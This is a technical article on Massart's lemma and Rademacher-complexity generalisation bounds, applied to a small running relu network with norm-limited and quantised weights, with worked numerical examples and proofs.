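# Massart's lemma and norm-based complexity bounds for neural networks

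## Generalisation, random signs and the networks considered

Massart's lemma is an inequality from probability theory. Given a finite set of vectors, a fair coin is tossed for each coordinate to get a string of random signs, and the vector that best matches those signs is chosen. The lemma bounds how good that match is on average, and the bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of vectors. Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, credits it to a paper Pascal Massart published in 2000. It is used mainly in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a predictor fitted to a finite sample will do on new data.

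Neural networks are a difficult case for that theory. Many have more adjustable weights than training examples, which is enough to overfit badly, yet they tend to do well on new data. One response is to bound the difference between training and test error using the magnitudes of the weights as well as their number. Massart's lemma is one tool for deriving such bounds. Researchers disagree about whether the bounds help explain why networks do well on new data.

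### Choosing a function after seeing the data

A training sample $S$ consists of $m$ labelled examples $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction. For classification the usual choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The training error of a predictor $f$ is its average loss on the sample, and its expected error is its mean loss on a fresh example:

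$$\hat R(f)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad R(f)=\mathbb E\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

The generalisation gap is $R(f)-\hat R(f)$, the expected error minus the training error. Wu (2025), in *Statistical Foundation of Learning*, writes the expected error as the training error plus this gap. The identity is trivial, but it describes the problem fairly, since only the training error can be observed. Some authors take the absolute value of the gap, but the signed version is the one that matters in practice, because it is not a problem if a predictor does better on new data than on the training data.

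The gap is easy to control for a function fixed in advance, because its losses on the sample are independent draws with mean $R(f)$ and their average is likely to be close to that mean. Cevher (2016), in *Advanced Topics in Data Sciences*, gives the standard bound for 0-1 loss: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the absolute gap is at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. With 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, this bound is 0.0066.

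Training breaks the assumption because the learner picks $f$ for its low training error, so the sample is no longer a fair test of it. Daskalakis, Shady and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization Theory and Rademacher Complexity*, give the extreme case. The inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the function equals 1 on the sample points and 0 everywhere else. Its sample average is 1 and its true mean is 0, however large the sample. If we swap the two values and treat the function as a loss, it describes a predictor that has memorised its training set, with no training error and an expected error of 1.

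The usual remedy is to bound the gap for every function the learner might have picked, all at once. Then it does not matter how the learner chose. Theorists call such a guarantee uniform convergence, and they call the set of candidates the function class. For a finite class $H$ the guarantee is cheap. The chance that at least one of $|H|$ functions has a misleading sample average is at most $|H|$ times the chance for a single function, and Cevher's bound becomes

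$$\sup_{f\in H}|R(f)-\hat R(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With a million candidate functions, the earlier figure rises from 0.0066 to 0.0126. The increase is small because the bound depends on the number of functions only through its logarithm.

A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, for which this formula gives no useful bound. Daskalakis and colleagues overstate the problem when they present the memorising function as evidence that no infinite class admits a bound, since they later bound the infinite class of intervals on the line in the same notes. The important property is how flexible the class is on the sample, and the number of functions in the class is a poor measure of that.

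Uniform convergence may also be more than a learner needs. Brown University's lecture slides *Rademacher Complexity* point out that a tight estimate matters only for functions near the best one. *AI4SLT* (2026) similarly argues that control over an entire class leads to loose rates, which a localised analysis can sharpen.

### Measuring flexibility with random signs

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m$ be random signs, independent values of $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half each. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class $F$ on a sample $S$ is

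$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i f(z_i)\right].$$

The supremum comes after the signs, so the class may answer each sign pattern with a different function.

The complexity is easy to calculate by hand in some cases. If $F$ contains one function, each $\sigma_i f(z_i)$ averages to zero, so the complexity is 0. If the functions take values $\pm1$ and together realise all $2^m$ sign patterns on the sample, some function matches any given pattern perfectly, so the sum is always $m$ and the complexity is 1. An intermediate case is a class of two constant functions, $+1$ and $-1$, on two examples. One function matches $(+,+)$ perfectly and the other matches $(-,-)$, while both score 0 on $(+,-)$ and $(-,+)$, so the average over the four patterns is one half. On 60,000 examples the same two functions have a complexity of only about 0.003, because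 long sequences of random signs are usually split almost evenly between $+1$ and $-1$.

Suppose the linear predictors $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ satisfy $\|w\|\le M$ and every input has Euclidean length at most $B$. For given signs $\sigma_i$, the $w$ that maximises $\sum_i\sigma_i\,w\cdot x_i$ points along $\sum_i\sigma_i x_i$, so the complexity is $M/m$ times the expected length of that sum. Its expected squared length is $\sum_i\|x_i\|^2$, since the cross terms average to zero. The complexity is therefore at most $MB/\sqrt m$, which does not depend on the input dimension. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, start from this fact and ask how far it extends to deep networks.

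The exact value is hard to compute for richer classes. With $\pm1$-valued functions, finding the supremum means finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes on randomly labelled data, which is computationally hard for some classes. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, prove that one draw of the signs gives a good estimate, but computing that estimate still requires solving the optimisation problem. This is why upper bounds that need only a few facts about the class are of interest.

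### From random signs to the gap

Let $G$ be the class of losses $g(z)=\ell(f(x),y)$, one for each predictor $f$, with values between 0 and 1. Write $\Phi(S)$ for the largest gap in the class, $\sup_{g\in G}(\mathbb E[g]-\frac1m\sum_i g(z_i))$. The awkward part is $\mathbb E[g]$, which depends on the unknown distribution. An argument called symmetrisation removes it with the help of a second sample $S'=(z'_1,\dots,z'_m)$, which exists only in the proof:

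$$\mathbb E\,\Phi(S)\;\le\;\mathbb E\sup_{g\in G}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\bigl(g(z'_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)\;=\;\mathbb E\sup_{g\in G}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\bigl(g(z'_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)\;\le\;2\,\mathfrak R_m(G).$$

Here $\mathfrak R_m(G)$ is the empirical complexity averaged over samples. The first inequality replaces $\mathbb E[g]$ by the average over $S'$ and moves the expectation outside the supremum. This cannot decrease the value, because we can then choose a different $g$ for each $S'$. The equality holds because $z_i$ and $z'_i$ have the same distribution. Swapping them changes the sign of one term without changing the expectation, so we can decide each swap by a coin toss. Finally, the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, and each of the two suprema contributes $\mathfrak R_m(G)$.

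This controls the average of $\Phi$. To control it on the sample at hand, the proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any function of independent variables that no single variable can change by much. Replacing one example changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/m$, and changes the empirical complexity by at most $1/m$ too. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* puts the pieces together: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $g$ in $G$ satisfies

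$$\mathbb E[g]\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m g(z_i)+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(G)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The fluctuation of $\Phi$ contributes 1 to the factor of 3, and replacing the average complexity with the empirical one contributes 2. With 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, this confidence term is 0.020, and the rest of the bound depends on the complexity.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) have since proved a two-sided version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their paper, *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, uses the average complexity in place of the empirical one. The work exposed a condition that textbooks tend to assume, that a supremum over functions has a well-defined probability distribution. This can fail when there are uncountably many functions. Their theorem covers uncountable classes whose parameters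 form a separable space (one that a countable set of points can approximate), provided each function's value varies continuously with the parameters. Bounded network outputs meet that condition.

### Classification and margins

For classifiers with values $\pm1$ the factor of 2 disappears. The 0-1 loss equals $(1-y f(x))/2$. The constant $\frac12$ averages to zero when multiplied by random signs, and $-\sigma_i y_i$ has the same distribution as $\sigma_i$. So the complexity of the losses is half that of the classifiers, and the gap is at most $\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)$ plus the confidence term. For a class that realises every sign pattern, this bound is at least 1 and therefore vacuous.

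*Rademacher complexity*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, derives the same factor of one half from the more general contraction principle. If each function $\phi_i$ is $M$-Lipschitz, meaning it stretches distances by a factor of at most $M$, then applying $\phi_i$ to the $i$-th output of every function in a class multiplies the complexity by at most $M$. The straight line that agrees with the 0-1 loss at $\pm1$ has a slope of magnitude one half, so using it as $\phi_i$ gives $M = 1/2$.

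A network's raw output is a real number, though, with its sign as the predicted class, and the 0-1 loss of a sign jumps at zero. No Lipschitz constant covers a jump. The way round is the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the best score of any other. With a single output and labels $\pm1$ it is $y f(x)$, if the two classes have scores $f(x)/2$ and $-f(x)/2$. Choose a threshold $\gamma>0$ before seeing the data, and charge an example 1 if its margin is zero or negative, 0 if its margin is at least $\gamma$, and a linearly interpolated amount in between. This cost is never below the 0-1 loss and has Lipschitz constant $1/\gamma$. Contraction then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $f$ in $F$,

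$$\Pr[y f(x)\le0]\;\le\;\text{average margin cost on } S\;+\;\frac2\gamma\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the complexity term and makes the training term harder to keep small.

### Layered networks and their norms

The networks in question alternate matrix multiplication with a fixed nonlinearity:

$$f(x)=W_L\,\mathrm{relu}\bigl(W_{L-1}\,\mathrm{relu}(\cdots\mathrm{relu}(W_1x))\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{relu}(t)=\max\{0,t\},$$

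with relu acting on each coordinate separately. The depth $L$ is the number of weight matrices, the width $h$ is the number of units in each hidden layer, $D$ is the number of inputs and $P$ is the total number of weights. The relu function is 1-Lipschitz, so contraction applies to it. It also satisfies $\mathrm{relu}(\alpha t)=\alpha\,\mathrm{relu}(t)$ for $\alpha\ge0$. Doubling one matrix and halving the next therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, which is a good reason to look at products of norms across layers and to distrust the norm of any single layer.

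Three matrix norms recur. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and is never smaller than the spectral norm. The row ℓ1 norm is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights over the units of a layer. They can differ a lot on the same 100 by 100 matrix:

| Matrix | Spectral | Frobenius | Row ℓ1 |
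|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Every entry 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entries 0.1 with random signs | about 2 | 10 | 10 |

A bound based on one norm can thus be much tighter or looser than a bound based on another, depending on how training changes the weights. The path norm treats the layers jointly by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from input to output and summing these products over all paths.

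### Conventions that change the constants

Published bounds are not always directly comparable, because definitions of complexity differ. Bartlett and Mendelson put an absolute value inside the supremum and a factor $2/m$ in front of the sum, whereas the definition above uses no absolute value and a factor $1/m$. Under their definition, a class that realises every sign pattern has complexity 2, and a single nonzero function no longer has complexity 0.

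Hsu (2020), in *Rademacher process*, explains how the two versions relate. The absolute value makes no difference to a class that contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$. Network classes under norm limits have this property, since negating the last weight matrix negates the output and changes no norm. Classes of losses generally lack it, and for them the absolute value loosens the bounds. In the 0-1 loss relation, UBC adds a term of $1/(2\sqrt m)$, about 0.002 at 60,000 examples. The effect on the contraction principle is larger, because its constant doubles and it needs the extra condition $\phi_i(0)=0$. A proof that works through a network layer by layer may pick up this factor of two at every layer, and Golowich and colleagues trace the exponential dependence on depth in an earlier bound to such a factor.

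### The running network

One small network makes the bounds concrete. It has 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 relu units, and one output clipped to $[-1,1]$, with no biases. So $D=100$, $h=100$ and $L=3$, and the number of weights is

$$P=100\times100+100\times100+100=20{,}100.$$

The network trains on $m=60{,}000$ examples with labels $\pm1$ and inputs of Euclidean norm at most 1. That is about three examples per weight, which is high for a modern network. Clipping is 1-Lipschitz, so it cannot increase the complexity, and it keeps every margin at or below 1.

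The complexity term is therefore smallest at the threshold $\gamma=1$. With $\delta=0.01$, the bound on the error rate is the training loss plus $2\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)+0.020$. An error rate never exceeds 1, so even with zero training loss the bound is vacuous unless the complexity $\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)$ is below 0.49. At $\gamma=0.1$, the complexity must be below 0.049.

A clipped linear predictor on the same data has complexity at most $M/\sqrt{60{,}000}$, or $0.0041M$. Its weight norm could reach about 120 before its bound became vacuous at $\gamma=1$. For the network, two hidden-layer matrices with the same Frobenius norm as the identity already multiply a product of norms by 100.

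## Massart's lemma: statement, proof and sharpness

On a fixed sample, each function in a class amounts to a vector of $m$ outputs, and the empirical Rademacher complexity depends only on the set of these vectors. Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of a finite set using the number of vectors in it and the length of the longest one. Let $A$ be a finite set of vectors in $\mathbb R^m$, each with Euclidean norm at most $r$. Then

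$$\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\max_{a\in A}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i a_i\right]\le\frac{r\sqrt{2\ln|A|}}{m}.$$

Functions with values between $-1$ and $1$ give vectors of norm at most $\sqrt m$, so their bound is $\sqrt{2\ln|A|/m}$, the form that Livni (2017) gives for finite classes in *Rademacher Bounds and Rademacher Calculus*. With 100 examples and 1,000 functions, the bound is 0.37. Increasing the number of functions to a million raises it only to 0.53, because squaring the number of functions doubles the logarithm and so multiplies the bound by $\sqrt2$.

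*Some Applications of Concentration Inequalities to Statistics* (Massart, 2000) is mainly about model selection, where a statistician chooses among families of models by adding a penalty for size to the training error. The lemma appears in the appendix, among inequalities that Massart calls "more or less classical and well known", and Massart proves it in a few lines. Learning theorists still use essentially the same proof.

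### The proof and what each step loses

Write $\sigma\cdot a$ for $\sum_i\sigma_i a_i$ and let $\mu=\mathbb E\max_{a\in A}\sigma\cdot a$, which is $m$ times the quantity in the lemma. The proof bounds $e^{\lambda\mu}$ for an arbitrary $\lambda>0$ and chooses $\lambda$ at the end. The steps, as in Kakade and Tewari (2008), in *Massart's Finite Class Lemma and Growth Function*, are:

$$\begin{aligned}
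e^{\lambda\mu}&\le\mathbb E\,\exp\Bigl(\lambda\max_{a\in A}\sigma\cdot a\Bigr)&&\text{(Jensen's inequality)}\\
&\le\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb E\,\exp(\lambda\,\sigma\cdot a)&&\text{(maximum at most sum)}\\
&=\sum_{a\in A}\prod_{i=1}^m\cosh(\lambda a_i)&&\text{(independence)}\\
&\le\sum_{a\in A}\exp\bigl(\lambda^2\|a\|^2/2\bigr)&&(\cosh x\le e^{x^2/2})\\
&\le|A|\,\exp\bigl(\lambda^2r^2/2\bigr)&&(\|a\|\le r).
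\end{aligned}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mu\le\frac{\ln|A|}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda r^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln|A|}/r$, where each term equals half of $r\sqrt{2\ln|A|}$. Dividing by $m$ gives the lemma.

The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The gap between the two depends on how much the maximum varies from one string of signs to another, and it is zero if the maximum is the same for every string.

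The next line replaces the largest of $|A|$ positive numbers by their sum. The sum is close to the largest number when one vector matches the signs far better than the rest, but it is $|A|$ times as large when all of them match equally well. For example, among 1,000 nearly identical sign vectors on 100 examples, the best matches the signs hardly better than any other, so the true complexity is close to 0, while the bound is still 0.37. Jensen's inequality and the sum each account for about half of the excess.

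The independence step is exact, and each sign contributes a factor $\frac12(e^{\lambda a_i}+e^{-\lambda a_i})=\cosh(\lambda a_i)$. It requires only that the signs of different examples be independent. The sums $\sigma\cdot a$ for different vectors share the same signs and may be strongly dependent, but the proof doesn't use their joint distribution. The lemma therefore holds for every finite set, and can be very loose when the vectors are similar.

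The inequality $\cosh x\le e^{x^2/2}$ follows from comparing power series, since the coefficient of $x^{2k}$ is $1/(2k)!$ on the left and $1/(2^kk!)$ on the right, and $(2k)!\ge 2^kk!$. The two functions are close for small $x$. With 1,000 sign-valued functions on 100 examples, $\lambda$ is 0.37, and the step adds only about 0.004 to the bound. Abernethy and Chang (2015), in *Rademacher Complexity and Massart's Lemma*, instead use Hoeffding's lemma, by which a mean-zero variable $X$ confined to an interval of width $w$ satisfies $\mathbb E\,e^{tX}\le e^{t^2w^2/8}$. Setting $w=2|a_i|$ gives the same factor as before. Their version of the step works for any independent mean-zero multipliers between $-1$ and $1$, not just random signs. *High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers* (2026) uses Hoeffding's lemma to prove a generalisation of Massart's lemma.

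Replacing every norm by $r$ costs nothing for sign vectors, which all have norm $\sqrt m$, but it can cost a lot if one vector is much longer than the others. The choice of $\lambda$ is forgiving: half or double the best value raises the bound by only 25%. (Livni's proof has $\lambda=r\sqrt{2\ln|A|}$, with $r$ multiplying where it should divide. This gives the stated bound only when $r=1$.)

### How tight the bound is

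The set of all $2^m$ sign vectors has complexity exactly 1. With $r=\sqrt m$ and $\ln|A|=m\ln2$, the lemma gives $\sqrt{2\ln2}\approx1.18$. The excess over 1 comes entirely from the step $\cosh x\le e^{x^2/2}$. If we keep the hyperbolic cosine, the bound on the complexity is $\ln(2\cosh\lambda)/\lambda$, which tends to 1 as $\lambda$ grows. For $\pm1$-valued functions, the lemma is worse than the trivial bound of 1 once $|A|$ exceeds $e^{m/2}$.

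Could a better proof replace $\sqrt2$ by a smaller constant? It could not, and sets of orthogonal sign vectors show why. When $m$ is a power of 2, there are $m$ sign vectors at right angles to one another. For $m=4$ they are

$$(1,1,1,1),\quad(1,-1,1,-1),\quad(1,1,-1,-1),\quad(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Adding their negatives gives eight vectors. Half of the 16 possible sign strings equal one of these vectors, giving a sum of 4, and the largest sum for each of the other strings is 2. The complexity is therefore $3/4$, against a bound of 1.02. The bound slowly becomes tighter as $m$ grows. Schmidt (2013), in *Nonlinearity measures of random Boolean functions*, studied these sets because cryptographers want functions that simple functions approximate badly. By one case of Schmidt's theorem, the expected maximum of $\sigma\cdot a$, divided by $\sqrt{2m\ln m}$, tends to 1. Massart's lemma bounds this expected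 maximum by $\sqrt{2m\ln(2m)}$ for the $2m$ vectors, and the ratio of this bound to $\sqrt{2m\ln m}$ also tends to 1. A version of the lemma with any constant below $\sqrt2$ would therefore fail for large enough $m$.

The sign vectors don't have to be exactly orthogonal; we can draw them at random. Then the products $\sigma_ia_i$ are independent fair signs, and the sums $\sigma\cdot a$ behave like independent random walks of $m$ steps. Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning*, show that the expected maximum of $d$ such walks approaches $\sqrt{2m\ln d}$ as first $m$ and then $d$ goes to infinity. They also prove an explicit lower bound, $0.09\sqrt{m\ln d}-2\sqrt m$, for $m\ge7$ and $d$ between 2 and $e^{m/3}$. This bound has the right order of growth but is positive only when $\ln d$ exceeds about 494, so it doesn't help at ordinary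 sizes. For those, we can calculate directly with binomial probabilities. For example, 1,000 random sign vectors on 100 examples have an average complexity of about 0.32, compared with the lemma's bound of 0.37.

So the bound is good for vectors that point in very different directions, but poor for clusters. One example of a cluster is a sign vector $b$ on 100 examples together with the 100 vectors that differ from it in a single coordinate. For almost any string of signs $\sigma$, one of these flips corrects a mismatch and raises the sum $\sigma\cdot b$ by 2. Since $\sigma\cdot b$ averages to zero, the complexity is $2/100 = 0.02$. The lemma gives 0.30, the same bound as for 101 unrelated sign vectors.

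### Moving the set

Subtracting the same vector $c$ from every member of $A$ can remove part of this looseness. It changes each sum by $-\sigma\cdot c$, which is the same for all members and averages to zero, so the complexity stays the same, but $r$ may shrink. UBC derives this invariance from a more general rule, that the complexity of the set of all sums $v+w$, with $v$ from one set and $w$ from another, is the sum of the two sets' complexities. In the cluster above, subtracting $b$ leaves the zero vector and 100 vectors of length 2, and the bound falls from 0.30 to 0.061.

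The best choice of $c$ is the centre of the smallest ball that contains $A$. *Rademacher Complexity* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) uses the average of the vectors and replaces $r$ by the largest distance from it. This often improves the bound, but not always. If 999 of 1,000 vectors lie close to $b$ and the other is $-b$, the average is close to $b$ and the largest distance is about $2\|b\|$, twice the original $r$.

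Subtracting $\frac12$ from every entry of a vector of 0-1 losses makes its norm exactly $\frac12\sqrt m$, which recovers the factor of one half between the complexity of classifiers and that of their losses.

The unshifted lemma can give a smaller bound for accurate classifiers, because a loss vector with $k$ mistakes has norm $\sqrt k$. For a million different loss vectors on 60,000 examples, each with at most 600 mistakes, it gives 0.0021, while the version centred on $\frac12$ gives 0.0107. A learner cannot restrict the class to functions that did well on the sample and then treat it as fixed in advance, so obtaining this gain requires a localised analysis, which *AI4SLT* recommends. Massart carries out such an analysis in the same paper as the lemma, by applying the lemma to functions near the best one. This improves the main term of the error bound from order $\sqrt{H/m}$ to order $H/m$,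 where $H$ is the expected logarithm of the number of distinct output vectors.

No single shift helps when the set consists of two tight clusters that are far apart. Chaining handles such sets by applying the lemma repeatedly, first to coarse differences between functions and then to finer ones.

### Absolute values, convex hulls and computer-checked versions

To cover the definition of complexity with an absolute value, we add the negative of every vector to the set, which at most doubles its size and leaves $r$ alone:

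$$\mathbb E_\sigma\max_{a\in A}\left|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_ia_i\right|\le\frac{r\sqrt{2\ln(2|A|)}}{m}.$$

For 1,000 sign-valued functions on 100 examples, the factor of 2 inside the logarithm raises the bound from 0.37 to 0.39. The factor is necessary because, for a single nonzero vector, the left side is positive but the right side would be zero without it, since $\ln1=0$. Livni overlooks this in the proof for finite classes, which has an absolute value on the left and only $\ln|F|$ on the right.

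*Optimal Sample Complexity for Max-Cut* (2026) proves a variant in which each vector has its own independent string of signs. The proof extends each vector to a longer one by placing it in its own block and filling the other blocks with zeros, then applies the ordinary lemma to the longer vectors and their negatives. Adding zeros doesn't change the norms, so the bound stays the same.

The lemma also covers some infinite sets at no extra cost. The convex hull of $A$ consists of all weighted averages of its members. For any string of signs, a weighted average of the sums $\sigma\cdot a$ is at most the largest of them, so the convex hull has the same complexity as $A$ itself. Linear predictors $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ with $\sum_j|w_j|\le W$ are an example. On a sample, their output vectors form the convex hull of $2D$ vectors, namely $W$ times each input coordinate and the negatives of these. If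 no coordinate exceeds $B$ in absolute value, the complexity is at most

$$WB\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2D)}{m}}.$$

With 100 inputs, 60,000 examples and $B=1$, this is $0.013W$.

Sonoda and colleagues include Massart's lemma in their Lean 4 library and use it to prove this bound for linear predictors. They define the expectation over signs as an average over the $2^m$ possible sign strings. The library defines complexity both with and without the absolute value, because the proof of Massart's lemma naturally bounds the version without it, and includes lemmas for converting between the two under certain conditions. They wrote most of the proofs by hand over more than two years. For *AI4SLT*, a second Lean 4 library, humans designed the proof strategies and AI agents filled in the steps. It covers chaining for families of random variables that satisfy the kind of exponential bound used in Massart's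 proof.

### Comparison with Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound

For a finite class fixed in advance, the direct argument behind Cevher's formula bounds the generalisation gap better than Massart's lemma does. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a tail bound for averages of bounded independent variables, and then a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities. For a million classifiers on 60,000 examples with $\delta=0.01$, it gave a bound of 0.0126.

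Using random signs gives a weaker bound than the direct argument. Abernethy and Chang bound the gap for $\pm1$-valued classifiers by the average Rademacher complexity plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$. Massart's lemma bounds the complexity by 0.0215, and the confidence term adds 0.0062, for a total of 0.028. Because of symmetrisation, the term that depends on the number of functions, $\sqrt{2\ln|H|/m}$, is exactly twice the corresponding $\sqrt{\ln|H|/(2m)}$ in the direct argument.

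The exponential-moment argument itself is not at fault. We could also bound the expected maximum of $\sigma\cdot a$ by a union bound on its tail, $\Pr[\max_a\sigma\cdot a\ge t]\le|A|e^{-t^2/(2r^2)}$, followed by integration over $t$. This leads to

$$\mu\le r\sqrt{2\ln|A|}+\frac{r}{\sqrt{2\ln|A|}},$$

which has the same leading term as Massart's lemma and an extra one. For 1,000 sign-valued functions on 100 examples, it gives a complexity of 0.40 in place of 0.37.

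A more serious limitation of the direct argument is that it needs a finite list of functions before the data arrive. According to Sonoda and colleagues, Bagnall and Stewart had a computer-checked version in 2019 and used it to certify small neural networks, but only for a finite set of possible parameters. Symmetrisation removes this restriction because, after introducing the random signs, the proof can hold the sample fixed and count functions with the same outputs on it as one vector.

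### From infinite classes to sign patterns

A class $F$ of $\pm1$-valued classifiers may be infinite, but on $m$ examples it can produce at most $2^m$ different vectors of outputs. As Wang, in *Vapnik-Chervonekis (VC) Theory*, points out, an infinite class has the same empirical Rademacher complexity as any finite class with the same outputs on the sample. The growth function $\Pi_F(m)$ is the largest number of sign patterns that $F$ can produce on any $m$ points. With $r=\sqrt m$, Massart's lemma gives

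$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\Pi_F(m)}{m}}.$$

A simple case is the threshold classifier on the line, which outputs $-1$ to the left of some point $t$ and $+1$ from $t$ onwards. There are infinitely many choices of $t$, but they label $m$ distinct examples in only $m+1$ different ways. For 60,000 examples, Massart's lemma gives a bound of 0.019.

The true value is about 0.0065, since the best threshold's sum depends on the highest point of a random walk, which grows like $\sqrt m$ with no logarithmic factor. Neighbouring thresholds disagree on only one example, so the vectors are again similar, but the lemma's bound does not use that similarity. The ratio of the bound to the true value therefore grows like $\sqrt{\ln m}$, a factor that chaining removes here.

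For richer classes, it is hard to count patterns directly. The usual substitute is the VC dimension $d$, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points on which the class produces every sign pattern. Up to $d$ points the growth function is $2^m$. Beyond that, a result usually called Sauer's lemma limits it to polynomial growth:

$$\Pi_F(m)\le\sum_{i=0}^d\binom mi\le\left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^d\qquad(m\ge d\ge1).$$

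Thresholds have $d=1$, and the sum is then $m+1$, which is exactly right. Combining Sauer's lemma with Massart's gives

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(em/d)}{m}}.$$

Linear classifiers through the origin with 100 inputs have VC dimension 100, so on 60,000 examples this bound is 0.16. It holds for every sample and for weights of any size.

Massart objected to using the VC dimension in this way because it is generally hard to compute or even estimate, and because its bound on the number of patterns is too pessimistic for the typical sample. He instead counted the patterns on the sample at hand and used a concentration inequality to show that the logarithm of this random count stays close to its mean. This avoids the pessimistic bound, but only if the patterns can be counted.

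The reduction works for any class with finitely many distinct output vectors on the sample, not only for classes with outputs of $\pm1$. *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* (2025) applies the reduction to rules with adjustable parameters that guide a solver for optimisation problems with whole-number variables. It divides the infinite parameter space into finitely many regions on which the outcome for every training problem is constant, then uses the version of Massart's lemma centred on the average vector. Networks whose weights take finitely many values are simpler to handle because the class itself is finite.

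A bound based only on sign patterns is weak for a network with real weights. At 60,000 examples, the VC bound on the complexity passes 1 when $d$ reaches about 11,200. The running network has 20,100 weights, and a class with that VC dimension would get a vacuous bound of 1.18. Shrinking the weights does not improve the bound, because multiplying a layer by a positive constant leaves the sign of every output unchanged.

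## Counting networks whose weights take finitely many values

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only finitely many networks of a given shape. If every weight has $b$ bits, there are at most $2^{bP}$ ways to set $P$ weights, and Massart's lemma applies directly to the whole class. Suppose that no output exceeds $R$ in absolute value. Each output vector on the sample then has norm at most $R\sqrt m$, and the lemma gives

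$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le R\sqrt{\frac{2bP\ln2}{m}}.$$

The network in the running example clips its output to $[-1,1]$, so $R=1$. With one bit per weight, so that each weight is either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, for example, the bound is 0.68. With 8-bit weights it is 1.93, which is vacuous, and with 32-bit weights (single precision) it is 3.86.

If each weight can take $Q$ values, $\ln Q$ replaces $b\ln2$. Ternary weights ($-1$, $0$ or $+1$) each take two bits to store, but $P$ of them have only $3^P$ possible settings. The bound is therefore 0.86, compared with 0.96 for weights that use all four two-bit values.

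The spacing of the values makes no difference, so the bound is the same for fixed-point and floating-point numbers. The bound assumes that the list of allowed values is fixed before training. Some quantisation methods choose the list afterwards, for example by clustering the trained weights, and then we must also count the possible lists. For the network in our running example, a list of 16 single-precision values adds only 512 bits to the 80,400 needed at four bits per weight.

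### Depth and width

Depth and width affect the bound only through the number of weights,

$$P=Dh+(L-2)h^2+h,$$

which is of order $Lh^2$ when the number of inputs is similar to the width. The bound therefore grows roughly in proportion to the width and to the square root of the depth.

| Network | Weights | 1 bit | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running network | 20,100 | 0.68 | 1.93 | 3.86 |
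| One more hidden layer of 100 units | 30,100 | 0.83 | 2.36 | 4.72 |
| Both hidden layers widened to 200 units | 60,200 | 1.18 | 3.34 | 6.67 |

Doubling the width multiplies the bound by 1.73. The factor is below 2 because the number of weights in the first layer only doubles, while the number between the hidden layers quadruples. Adding a hidden layer multiplies the bound by 1.22. An extra weight raises the bound by the same amount wherever it is in the network, however little it affects the output.

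For $R=1$, the bound is below 1 only if the weights take up fewer than $m/(2\ln2)$ bits in total, or about 0.72 bits per training example. With 60,000 examples, the limit is about 43,000 bits, or 2.15 bits per weight for the network in the running example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the logarithm of the class size as the length of a description of one member of the class, and interprets finite-class bounds as a form of Occam's razor. A predictor whose description is much shorter than the list of training labels is unlikely to fit arbitrary labels, so a good fit is evidence of a real pattern.

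### Norms as limits on the output and on the count

The bit count does not depend on the size of the weights. Constraining their norms can improve the bound by reducing $R$ or the number of settings.

The relu function never increases a vector's length, and each weight matrix multiplies it by at most the matrix's spectral norm. For an input of length at most 1, the output therefore has magnitude at most the product of the spectral norms. If we allow only networks where this product is at most $s$, then $R=\min(1,s)$. For $s=0.5$ and one-bit weights, the bound on the complexity falls from 0.68 to 0.34.

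This gain does not help with classification. A network whose outputs never exceed 0.5 has no margin above 0.5, so the margin threshold $\gamma$ must also be lowered for the training cost to reach zero. The error bound contains the complexity multiplied by $2/\gamma$, and halving both $R$ and $\gamma$ leaves this product unchanged.

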